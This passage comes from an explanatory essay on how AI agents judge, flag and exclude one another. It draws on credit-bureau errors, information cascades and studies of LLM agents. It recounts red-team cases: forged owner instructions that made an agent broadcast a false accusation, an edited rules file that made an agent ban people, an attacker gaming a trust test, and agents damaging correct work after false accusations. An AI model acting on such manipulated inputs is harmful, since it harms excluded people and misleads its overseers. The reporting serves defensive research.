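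The flag is still useful evidence, because it lowers the chance that an agent is good from 99% to 68%. By the formula in the first section, a buyer whose possible loss is nine times its possible gain should refuse a flagged agent, while a buyer for whom the two are equal should deal with it. Someone who hears only that the agent is on a list can't make this distinction. They may treat a 32% chance of bad conduct as a certainty and repeat it to others as fact.

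### When a second flag adds evidence

A second detector of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. About 90 of the bad agents then get flags from both detectors, but only four of the good ones do, so about 4% of the agents with two flags are good. If the second detector copies the first, that share stays at 68%. In the table, the second detector copies some of the first one's verdicts and assesses the other agents independently.

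| Verdicts the second detector copies | Bad agents with two flags | Good agents with two flags | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| 10% | 91 | 23 | 20% |
| 25% | 91 | 52 | 36% |
| 50% | 93 | 101 | 52% |
| All | 95 | 198 | 68% |

Even a little copying undoes much of the benefit.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that an agent may also store its own early error in memory as an assumption, then later find it there and mistake it for corroboration.

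### One credit file, many decisions

The three national credit bureaus in the United States are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Lenders, debt collectors and courts supply the information in their files, and scoring companies turn each file into a number. The best-known score, FICO, runs from 300 to 850. Its maker, Fair Isaac, bases about 35% of the score on whether a person has paid on time, about 30% on how much they owe, and the rest on the length of their credit history, their recent applications and the kinds of credit they use.

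These files let a bank lend to someone it has never dealt with. Without them, the bank would have to charge every stranger for the average risk, so careful borrowers would pay for careless ones.

Maneesha Mithal, an associate director at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that companies use credit reports to make decisions about insurance, employment and housing as well as credit. One lender's mistake can therefore raise a person's insurance premium and prevent them from renting an apartment.

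A false record can even help cause the default it predicts. Suppose a borrower can spare $430 a month for a car loan. A five-year loan of $20,000 costs $396 a month at 7% interest but $465 at 14%. If a false record of a late payment raises the borrower's rate from 7% to 14%, they can't afford the payments and may eventually default.

The lender's records then show a borrower with a low score who failed to repay, which looks like evidence that the score was right. The same could happen to an AI agent if a false report forces it to put up a larger deposit, leaving it less money for the computing it needs to do good work. Mistaken refusals, by contrast, leave no record, as in the market of 1,000 suppliers in the first section.

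### How often credit files are wrong

The FTC ran the most careful study of errors in these files. Its researchers recruited 1,001 people whose demographics and credit scores matched those of the general public. Each participant reviewed their reports from the three bureaus with a trained helper, who looked for errors that could affect their credit standing. Participants disputed the errors through the normal legal process. The researchers then obtained new reports and had Fair Isaac recalculate the scores of those whose reports had changed.

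| Result | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one potentially important error | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed as a result | 206 | 21% |
| Had a different credit score after the change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk category | about 50 | 5% |

The last row matters most for exclusion, since the people in it had probably been paying more for credit because of an error. Most of the other errors made little difference. According to the FTC's announcement, about one participant in 20 had a score change of more than 25 points, and only one in 250 had a change of more than 100. Still, if the 5% figure holds for the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files, that is about ten million people.

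The researchers counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report. This could overstate the number of errors, because a bureau may delete a correct entry that it can't verify in time. It could also understate the number, because a bureau may refuse to correct a real error. Participants also had no reason to dispute errors in their favour, such as a debt missing from the file.

Newer figures are less reliable. In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024), 44% of the volunteers who managed to check their reports found at least one error, and 27% found an error about their debts. But people who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer for such a project, and nobody checked whether the errors were real. Consumer Reports notes that its sample of more than 4,000 people was not nationally representative.

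Complaint counts are an even weaker guide to how many files contain errors. The *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) counts about 5.8 million complaints in 2025 about credit reports and similar files, such as background checks. These made up 88% of all complaints the agency received, and the most common subject was incorrect information. However, one person can complain about up to four companies in a single submission. Some businesses also dispute accurate entries to try to raise their customers' scores, and the CFPB lists AI tools that act for consumers among the reasons for the increase in complaints.

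Some errors make one event look like several. Mithal described a case in which the FTC accused HireRight, which checks the backgrounds of job applicants, of listing the same criminal offence more than once in a report and, in numerous cases, of including the wrong person's records. An employer who saw three entries for one offence could easily think that the applicant had offended three times. HireRight agreed to pay a $2.6 million civil penalty.

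### What it takes to correct a file

American law gives people a way to find and challenge errors. If a lender, landlord or employer turns someone down because of a report, it must tell them which bureau supplied it. The person can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. The bureau must investigate, usually within 30 days, and a lender that discovers it supplied false information must send the bureau a correction.

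When a buyer's gate filters an AI agent out of a search, the agent gets no notice, and its operator may see only a drop in business.

Even with a notice, a mistaken record can be hard to correct. ProPublica (2026) reports that the credit score of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, fell by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She disputed the debt twice with the credit bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt, but they did not address her documents. When she sent TransUnion a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible, the company replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026, and TransUnion settled a few months later.

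Three bureaus agreed that Sheppard owed the money. If each checked only with the loan company, their agreement was no more evidence than the company's own claim, which was wrong. The CFPB's annual report describes other people's complaints that the bureaus simply accepted what the suppliers of the information told them.

Understaffing may explain part of this. According to ProPublica, TransUnion had 171 workers in 2021 to respond to disputes covering 38 million entries. If they had handled every entry themselves, they would have had about half a minute for each. TransUnion says it has since hired more people.

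The bureaus also have less reason to correct errors when nobody forces them to. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of CFPB complaints in the customer's favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025, after a new administration stopped most of the agency's work. Experian says it investigates all legitimate complaints and that most recent ones are not legitimate. A rise in bogus complaints could lower the success rate, but Equifax, which had signed an agreement with the CFPB in January 2025 to improve how it handles disputes, also faced such a rise and did not show a similar decline.

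An operator of AI agents can have software file thousands of disputes at almost no cost, so a registry that accepts every dispute lets bad agents clean their records. A registry that sends standard rejections instead leaves honest agents stuck with false records. CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) shows that consumers and credit bureaus can disagree even about whether a problem was raised before. About 90% of people who complained about a bureau said they had already tried to resolve the problem with it, but TransUnion confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 30% of cases.

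### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In 2011, a Californian named Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a local Nissan dealer. As SCOTUSblog recounts, TransUnion sold businesses a service that warned them if a customer's first and last names matched a name on the US Treasury's sanctions list. Ramirez's name matched two entries, neither of which referred to him, and he could not buy the car.

According to the appeals court's opinion in *Ramirez v. TransUnion* (2020), the software compared only first and last names, although TransUnion could run more accurate searches. Another appeals court had already warned the company about this practice in 2010. A name match is weak evidence because very few people are on the list and many people share a name with someone who is. Also comparing dates of birth would have provided a second, largely independent check.

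Ramirez called the Treasury, which sent him to TransUnion. TransUnion's staff repeatedly told him there was no alert on his report. The company also sent consumers letters that wrongly suggested it had removed the alerts, and did not tell them how to dispute the matches.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whom TransUnion had flagged in the same way. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, or about $7,300 each, and the appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million. In June 2021, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of them could not sue for damages over the false alerts. According to the Federalist Society's summary, TransUnion had sent reports containing alerts to third parties for only 1,853 of them during the period the case covered. The majority held that the other 6,332 had not shown concrete harm, because a risk of future harm was not enough.

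A false flag that nobody has read has not yet caused a loss, so the majority was right in one sense. But it can cause one as soon as somebody looks it up. The ruling therefore weakens a bureau's incentive to correct a false record before anyone sees it, when a correction would prevent all the damage.

### Different judges, the same mistakes

Judges can make the same mistake without copying one another. Several lenders, for example, may buy the same software or train their own on the same data. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture.

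Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that hire from the same group of candidates. They showed that every firm can have good reason to adopt a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own judgment, even though the firms would make better hires overall if they all kept their own methods. After one firm hires the algorithm's top-ranked candidate, the next firm to use it gets the second-ranked one. If that firm had used its own judgment, it might have noticed someone the algorithm underrated.

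This result depends on each candidate taking only one job. A software agent can often serve many buyers at once, so buyers lose less from all preferring the same one. Agents that the shared algorithm underrates still lose out, because no buyer evaluates them differently.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that one employer who rejects applicants for an arbitrary reason does not usually wrong them, since they can apply elsewhere. The moral problem arises when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because an arbitrary rule can then exclude a person from a whole range of opportunities. By this argument, a false positive in a registry that every buyer uses needs a justification, while the same error in one buyer's private records is mostly bad luck.

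In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined competing commercial systems for tasks such as recognizing speech and judging the sentiment of a text, and counted the cases that every system got wrong. If three systems each fail 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three should fail together in 0.1% of cases. They found that joint failures were more common than independence would predict.

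They also found that improving a system rarely reduced joint failures, because most of the gains came in cases that a competing system already handled correctly. This suggests that a registry could cut its overall error rate without helping the agents that every judge gets wrong. However, the tasks were not decisions about whom to hire or trust, and some inputs, such as a noisy recording, are hard for any system.

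Language models from different companies also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that picked at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

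These studies used models from 2025 or earlier and did not ask the models to judge other agents. The people running a registry need to know how often a second model also flags a good agent that the first has wrongly flagged. If the figure were 30% in the example at the start of this section, about 59 good agents, instead of four, would have two flags. About 40% of the agents with two flags would then be good, even though neither model had seen the other's verdict.

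### Warnings and accusations among AI agents

In early 2026, for *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six LLM agents email accounts, long-term memory and access to shared chat channels. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to make them misbehave. In several cases, agents passed on judgments about people.

In one case, one agent usefully warned another. Natalie Shapira separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel, Doug recognized a pattern in the requests and described it to Mira. Shapira had begun with a normal conversation about research, then asked for a list of files, and then asked the agent to move one. Mira decided to stop carrying out such requests from Shapira.

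The warning was accurate, since Shapira was testing the agents. It was also easy to check, because Doug described what had happened and Mira could compare this with its own experience. Mira refused only the kind of request that the warning was about and did not cut Shapira off altogether.

Shapira later tested whether the same readiness to share warnings could do harm. She posed as the owner of an agent called Ash and told it that Haman Harasha, a person she had made up, was threatening to hurt the owner and all Jews. She told Ash to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed all its contacts, and within minutes several members of the research team were asking about the message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook but couldn't, because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason.

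Ash gave its contacts nothing they could check. The case shows how quickly an agent can broadcast an accusation after one forged instruction, but not that other agents would have believed it. Only people responded, and they asked questions or complained about spam. Shapira and colleagues say that the invented man's reputation suffered among the agents, but report no agent refusing to deal with him.

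Another case did lead to exclusions. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for its chat server and to save a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules, and later added a table of banned members with invented offences, such as violence. When he asked Ash to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server, including Shapira. Ash had also sent the link to another agent unprompted. An agent that follows a shared list therefore trusts anyone who can later edit it, as well as those who wrote the version it first read.

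Agents can also reach the right verdict through a check that would not have caught a wrong one. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly suspected a trick. They asked the chat account, which confirmed that it belonged to the owner, and then treated each other's agreement as extra assurance. But an impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer, so both agents would have been wrong if the email had been true.

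These are all single cases from an exploratory study, and Shapira and colleagues did not measure how often such behaviour occurs. In other tests, an agent refused to pass on malicious messages to other agents, even after more than a dozen attempts to get around its objections.

### False claims that outlast their source

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the measurements that *Agents of Chaos* lacks, but for false claims in general rather than accusations. In its main experiments, one agent promoted a false claim to five others, such as that a nonexistent product belongs to a certain category. In each of ten rounds, the five agents read messages from their neighbours, searched a small simulated web, updated their private memories and decided whether to accept the claim. Those that accepted it published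 articles that the others could find.

Yu and colleagues did this with 540 invented claims and ten language models. The table shows how often six of the models accepted the claims, both when asked directly with no other information and after ten rounds.

| Model | Accepted when asked directly | Accepted after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 40% |
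| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 95% |

The newest models were the most resistant, but even they accepted at least a third of the claims. A single promoter produced most of the effect. In a test with five honest agents, acceptance was 84% with one promoter and 89% with five.

The agents had little chance to find out the truth, because the simulated web contained nothing about the invented items except what agents had written. This makes the results less surprising, but an agent that hears an accusation against an unfamiliar supplier is in much the same position. The Qwen models accepted more of the false claims about commerce (98%) than of those about mathematics (72%), where they could use their own knowledge to spot an error.

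To see whether the claims would fade, Yu and colleagues withdrew the promoter after the fifth round but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance of the claims had changed by less than one percentage point and was almost the same as in runs where the promoter had stayed active. The test covered only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, so newer models might recover better. But the false articles were still easy to find, and the agents had no new evidence against the claims.

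Corrections helped more than general caution. Without any countermeasure, the agents accepted 84% of the claims. Reminding them to think independently reduced this to 80%, and labelling the web's original pages as official hardly changed the acceptance rate. Once a claim's promoter had left, adding articles that refuted it reduced acceptance to 57%, and sending a correction directly to every agent reduced it to 28%.

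The direct correction reduced unanimous acceptance even more. All five agents accepted the claim in 82% of cases without countermeasures, but in only 11% with the correction. If each claim had been an accusation against a supplier, and agents that accepted it had refused to deal with that supplier, the supplier would have lost every partner in these cases.

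## Should an agent defer to the network's verdict?

An agent that learns of a negative verdict on another agent can follow it, ignore it, or weigh it against what it already knows. Weighing it should give the best decisions, but that requires information that a flag or score alone doesn't include.

### A buyer with its own experience

The detector in the previous section flagged 95% of bad agents and 2% of good ones, so a bad agent was 47.5 times as likely to be flagged as a good one. A buyer can use odds to combine a flag with its own record of a supplier. For each piece of evidence, the buyer multiplies the odds that the supplier is good by the probability of that evidence if the supplier is good, divided by its probability if the supplier is bad.

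1. Before the flag, the buyer thinks the supplier is 99% likely to be good. The odds are 99 to 1.
2. The flag divides the odds by 47.5, which leaves 2.08 to 1, or 68%.
3. The buyer has dealt with the supplier ten times, and every dealing was honest. If a good supplier is honest with probability 0.99 and a bad one with probability 0.8, each dealing multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.8, and all ten multiply them by 8.4. The odds rise to 17.5 to 1, or about 95%.

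If the buyer's possible loss is nine times its possible gain, its threshold is 0.9, so it should continue. Seven honest dealings would have been enough to bring its estimate back above 0.9. A stranger with the same threshold and only the flag to go on should refuse, and both agents would be using the flag correctly.

The answer depends on how bad suppliers behave. If they are honest in 95% of dealings, ten good experiences raise the estimate only to 76%. If they recognize influential buyers and never cheat them, the ten dealings provide no evidence and the estimate stays at 68%. Private experience can also lower the estimate. Under the original figures, it falls to 41% after nine honest dealings and one dishonest one.

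### What the network knows better

A network's members have usually had more dealings with a supplier than any one buyer has, which matters most when cheating is rare. If a supplier cheats in one dealing out of 20, a buyer has a 60% chance of noticing nothing wrong in ten dealings. Across 200 dealings with all its customers, the chance that nobody is cheated is below one in 20,000. This advantage disappears if most of the reports repeat one accusation.

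Speed is another reason to defer, as the Ericsson simulation of faulty tools illustrated. It justifies refusing first and checking afterwards, but it gives the buyer no reason to skip the check. Software can often read the evidence behind a flag in seconds.

A common verdict also prevents quarrels over who is bad. When agents keep private records, such quarrels can spread from a single misreading. But with a common verdict, agents may punish anyone who disagrees. Suppose dealing with a flagged supplier damages the buyer's reputation, and this harm is half as large as the buyer's gain from a good dealing. The buyer's threshold then rises from 0.9 to 0.95. The buyer in the example, at 94.6%, would now refuse a supplier it had good reason to trust, and the network would lose the reports of an agent that knew the supplier well. Agents can avoid many of these quarrels by publishing their reasons.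 An observer who knows about the ten honest dealings need not conclude that the buyer is careless.

### What deference costs

A buyer should discount a verdict based on copied evidence but not ignore it, since even one flag is informative. Manipulation, however, can make a verdict worthless. If an attacker can pay to have a good supplier flagged as easily as others can get a bad one flagged, a flag should not change the buyer's estimate of whether the supplier is bad. Private experience can also be manipulated, since a cheat can treat each buyer well until a large order arrives. A buyer should therefore consider how much it would cost to fake each kind of evidence.

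The threshold formula leaves out harm to the party being judged, which is greatest when every buyer follows the same rule. This objection applies more strongly to the people who design a shared gate than to a single buyer.

The accused agent may also make a false verdict look true. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes tests in which LLM agents finished a task correctly and then faced a false accusation they could not check. Across 14 recent models, such accusations led agents to damage correct work in up to 60% of runs. Stronger models often did this after finding the evidence that supported their original work. An accused agent's apology or hasty correction is therefore weak evidence that the accusation was right. The study recommends leaving the work alone and asking for the missing evidence, which would also suit a buyer that hears an unexplained accusation.

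### How a herd stops learning

Deference also removes independent checks. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly. The second group called this an information cascade.

Suppose buyers decide one after another whether to deal with a supplier that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each buyer runs a private check that is right 70% of the time. Buyers can see earlier buyers' choices but not the results of their checks, and they toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

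1. The first buyer's check says that the supplier is bad, so it refuses.
2. The second buyer can infer what the first one's check showed. If its own check agrees, it refuses too. If not, the evidence is balanced and it tosses a coin.
3. If the second buyer refuses, the third sees two refusals. Even if its own check is favourable, there is a 57% chance that the supplier is bad. It refuses whatever its check says.
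4. The fourth buyer knows that the third would have refused anyway, so it learns nothing from that refusal. It is in the same position as the third buyer and also refuses, as does everyone after it.

The first two buyers both choose correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, and both choose wrongly with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. Otherwise their choices differ and cancel out, and the next two buyers start over. The herd therefore ends up wrong about 25% of the time (0.195/0.79). A lone buyer relying on its own check would be wrong 30% of the time, so a thousand buyers do little better than one. A majority vote among 25 independent checks would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

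*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), describes both this complete halt in learning and the fragility of the resulting behaviour. A herd is fragile because it rests on very few checks. If the third buyer had published its favourable result, a fourth buyer with a favourable check would have estimated a 36% chance that the supplier was bad and done business with it.

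The model leaves out what buyers learn from dealing with a supplier. Buyers who follow the herd in accepting a bad supplier soon have bad dealings to report, so they should correct that mistake sooner than if they had refused a good supplier and had no dealings to learn from.

Later theorists found conditions that make herds more or less reliable. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that a herd eventually chooses correctly if private signals can be strong enough to overturn any public belief. For software agents, a conclusive test of a supplier's work could be such a signal. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin showed in 2010 that followers who mistake every earlier choice for an independent judgment can become almost certain of a wrong answer.

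### Herds in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in 1997 by asking students to guess, one after another, which of two urns the experimenters were drawing balls from. Each student saw one ball privately and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed often, and some were wrong. In 2007, Jacob Goeree and colleagues found that cascades in longer sequences kept collapsing and forming again, and that when they changed direction, they moved from wrong to right more often than the reverse.

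People seem to correct herds because they are stubborn. Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 analysis of 13 such experiments found that participants typically went against their own signal only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. This made their own guesses less accurate, but it also meant the guesses still revealed private information.

LLM agents may correct herds less reliably. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Music Lab experiment, in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets. Agents picked four titles from a list of 48 new songs, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one population of 1,440 agents chose without seeing other agents' recommendations. Another 16 populations of 720 agents saw running totals of recommendations,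 and eight of these also saw the most recommended songs listed first.

Hashemi and colleagues looked for correction by comparing the earlier and later halves of each run. Among people, later choices were closer to independent judgments in 15 of the 16 markets. Among LLM agents, the changes went in both directions and averaged almost zero when the list was in order of popularity. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents in those populations predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did.

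More capable models strayed less from their independent judgments, and GPT-5 came close to the human result. The comparison is rough because the people listened to songs and could sample as many as they liked. Each population also consisted of copies of one model. A market with many kinds of agent might have more varied opinions, and so more chances to end herding.

An operator may be able to predict such behaviour before deployment. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measured how an agent's willingness to share a post changed with how many of its contacts had already shared it. A mathematical model using only this measurement predicted whether posts would spread through whole networks of agents and how many initial sharers that would take. A similar test could measure how many other agents must refuse a supplier before an agent refuses it too.

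### Following peers, right or wrong

Questions with known answers can show when deference helps. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) first had 23 openly available models answer such questions alone, then told them that four peers had all given a different answer. When the peers were wrong, the models abandoned 23% of their correct answers on a broad knowledge test, 55% on graduate-level science and 71% on obscure facts. Peers who claimed to be certain persuaded the models less than peers who just stated an answer.

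Some of this yielding is reasonable. The models knew only 9% of the obscure facts, and an agent that is nearly always wrong on its own should listen to others. Hussain and Nielbo therefore also measured how often models accepted a correction when they were wrong and their peers were right. Instructions to be more independent made models resist correct peers as well as incorrect ones. Reflection, a method from *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), raised the share of correct answers they kept on the knowledge test by 7.9 percentage points, but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 15.3 points.

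Only an independent check improved both resistance to wrong peers and acceptance of right ones. In subjects such as mathematics, where a model could work out the answer, reasoning step by step raised resistance by 7.2 points and acceptance by 9.6. It did not improve both for facts that the models had to recall. By analogy, telling an agent to be sceptical of verdicts would make it ignore more true warnings as well as more false ones, while giving it a way to test the supplier could help it heed the true ones and ignore the false ones.

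In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave four small models six simulated peers. The models dropped 16% of their correct answers when the peers were divided and 63% when the peers all agreed on a wrong answer. When the peers all agreed on the correct answer, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose by much less, from 33% to 52%. This gap may be partly because the questions a model first gets wrong tend to be harder. The models were also more likely to adopt a peer's answer, right or wrong, if the peer had a title such as "research director".

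Group labels had a similar effect in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, where Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7% when they were labelled as the model's own group and 7.6% when they were labelled as another. Even meaningless colour names made a difference. Reasoning step by step halved the rate for unlabelled peers and removed most of the group effects. Models from one company tend to share errors, as the previous section described, so an agent that gives more weight to agreement among its own kind is usually favouring weaker evidence.

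Lies that sound like eyewitness reports are especially damaging. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave each of five agents part of a story about an object that characters moved around. Together, the agents had enough information to work out where it ended up. A majority found the correct location in 72.5% of runs when everyone was honest, but in only 14.2% when one key witness lied. Another witness had seen the final move and told the truth, but by the last round, the remaining three agents endorsed the liar's location in 71% of their statements and the honest witness's in 25%.

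A lie can mislead a group even after the liar has left. In some runs with GPT-5.5, the witness gave false testimony and left before the discussion began. The group then found the truth 47 percentage points less often than when the witness left without testifying, because honest agents kept repeating the lie. Observers who had seen none of the events and only read the discussion were more cautious. They settled on the location the liar had named in 18 cases, compared with 51 for the participants, but they found the truth no more often. Yan and colleagues ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, which may have made them easier to mislead.

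### When agents follow a trust score

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system tells agents how much to trust one another. They began with a model that sociologists use for group discussion. In each round, an agent's new belief is

*γ* × initial belief + (1 − *γ*) × [*α* × current belief + (1 − *α*) × neighbours' average belief]

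Here *γ* is the agent's attachment to its initial belief, and *α* is its reluctance to change its current one. The average gives more weight to neighbours the agent trusts more. When fitted to discussions among LLM agents, the formula accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in their beliefs.

The formula shows why an attacker's position matters. Suppose *γ* is 0.2, *α* is 0.5 and one attacker never changes its mind. Honest agents that start with no belief in the attacker's claim end up 67% convinced if the attacker is the hub through which all messages pass. If instead six agents all talk to one another and weight their five neighbours equally, the honest ones end up only 29% convinced.

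In experiments with six language models, groups of six agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds while one agent defended a wrong answer. That agent turned honest agents from right to wrong in 65% of cases when it was at the hub of the network, the position held by a registry that every buyer consults. The figure was 33% when all the agents could talk to each other and 24% when the agent defending the wrong answer was at the edge.

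Abedini and colleagues then added trust scores. The system's owner tested each agent on ten questions with known answers, attached the agent's score to its messages and told the other agents to follow high scorers rather than the majority. The table shows how often the attacker caused honest agents to change a right answer to a wrong one. In the last two columns, the attacker answered the test questions honestly to earn a high score before it attacked.

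| Model | No scores | Fixed scores | Fixed scores, attacker games the test | Scores updated later, attacker games the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Deference protected every group while the scores were accurate, but made every group far more vulnerable once an attacker had earned a high score. The owner updated the scores by checking agents' answers on a random 20% of later questions. This repaired most of the damage, although three of the five models still did worse than with no scores. The attacker had the advantage of knowing when the test took place, but the owner knew the right answers, which a registry of suppliers often does not.

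*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) helps agents learn from past interactions which peers to trust, and it acknowledges the same danger of relying on peers that later fail or are taken over by an attacker.

MiniRep, a system by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), reduces this danger by combining each agent's record with a check of its current answer. In one example, ten agents look for the centre of a circle. Seven give the right answer, but three with excellent records give the same wrong one and can win a vote weighted by reputation. MiniRep reduces the weight of any answer that looks wrong or suspicious, even if the agent that gave it has a good record. It also caps the combined influence of agents that run on the same underlying model, so that copies of one model aren't counted as separate sources.

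Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep on groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, under 112 combinations of attack and group for each type of task. On competition mathematics under attack, MiniRep got 62.0% of answers right, compared with 54.4% for the best of seven alternatives, which included EigenTrust and the beta rule. It was 7.5 points ahead even when nobody attacked, so much of its advantage may come from choosing better answers rather than from resisting manipulation. On programming under attack it led by only 0.2 points, and results on labelling emotions were mixed. The researchers replayed stored answers without debate, so the tests measure how well MiniRep combines answers, not how agents would respond to its scores.

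### What a verdict has to come with

Whether the buyer with ten honest dealings should continue or refuse depends on facts that a bare flag leaves out. The table applies the earlier calculation to different explanations of the verdict, again with a threshold of 0.9.

| What the buyer finds out | Chance that the supplier is good | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One detector flagged the supplier | 95% | continue |
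| A second detector copied the first one's flag | 95% | continue |
| A second detector, which copies half of the first one's verdicts, also flagged it | 90.2% | continue, just |
| An independent second detector also flagged it | 27% | refuse |
| The supplier had a new owner for the last three of the ten dealings, and the flag concerns that owner | 80% | refuse |
| An attacker bought the flag and could have bought one against anybody | 99.9% | continue |

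An agent therefore needs to know what evidence is behind a verdict, how many independent sources it came from, and when the observation was made. The evidence includes what somebody observed and how often the same observation would lead to a flag against a good agent. There can be far fewer independent sources than reports. The date matters because good dealings from before a change of owner or behaviour are weak evidence about the supplier now.

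If a buyer can't find out how many sources a verdict has, it should treat the verdict as coming from one source, however many agents repeat it. The weight it gives that source should depend on how often the registry's flags have proved right. A buyer with no such record and no experience of the supplier has little basis for discounting the flag, so with a threshold of 0.9 it will usually do best to refuse.

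### Reporting what happened, apart from what to do

An agent that follows a verdict can accidentally make it look like new evidence. Suppose a stranger sees one flag, correctly estimates that the supplier is 68% likely to be good, refuses to deal and reports its distrust. If the next buyer treats this report as a second independent flag, its estimate falls to 4%, although nobody has observed anything new. A buyer that stands to lose as much as it could gain should have dealt with the supplier at 68% but will now refuse.

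The stranger could prevent this by reporting that it refused because of the existing flag and has never dealt with the supplier. The buyer with ten dealings could report when they took place and that all ten were honest, and separately report its decision to continue. Other agents could then add the ten dealings to their own evidence and apply their own thresholds. Jøsang's advice to pass on recommendations unaltered serves the same purpose.

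An agent should also record the result of its own check before it looks at the verdict. It may still change its mind, as the models in Qu and colleagues' experiment did even though they could see their first answers. But if it publishes the original result, later agents can use that result even when it follows the crowd. In the cascade example, buyers who published their results would have moved towards the 2% error rate of 25 pooled checks.

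Agents may have little reason to make and share their own observations. Running a check costs money, and a buyer that intends to follow the other agents' verdict gains nothing from the result. Details of past dealings may also be confidential. Putting observations in a separate field doesn't make them true, since the liar in Yan and colleagues' experiment claimed to be an eyewitness. An observation is stronger evidence if other agents can test it, for example by running the supplier's code again or confirming that a payment took place.

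## Rules that limit exclusion and let agents return

A buyer that weighs a flag carefully still cannot save a good supplier that everyone else refuses. The registry's operator can help by setting rules for how long reports count, how many it takes to exclude an agent, and how an excluded agent can return. Email servers have automatically refused mail from one another since the 1990s, and their operators have tried several such rules.

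### How email servers exclude one another

An email blocklist is a list of internet addresses that its operator considers sources of spam. Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, date the first public one to 1997 and count more than 700 in operation. An operator may list an address that sends mail to a spam trap (a mailbox that no person uses), or one whose server lets strangers send spam through it. A mail server then checks each sender, as a guide by ZyTrax describes:

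1. It takes the internet address of the computer that is sending the message.
2. It reverses the order of the numbers in the address and adds the blocklist's domain name.
3. It looks up the result in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses.
4. If the directory has an entry under that name, the address is on the blocklist.

A mail server that finds a sender's address on a DNS blacklist can reject the message or treat the listing as one piece of evidence in a spam score. Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, recommends that each entry include text explaining why the address is listed. Mail servers often put this text in the error message, so the sender learns why the server rejected the message.

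Some blocklist operators list a whole range of addresses because a few addresses in it sent spam, which also blocks the others. Lewis and Sergeant accept this if the operator discloses it, since whoever runs a mail server can then decide whether the list is too aggressive for their purposes.

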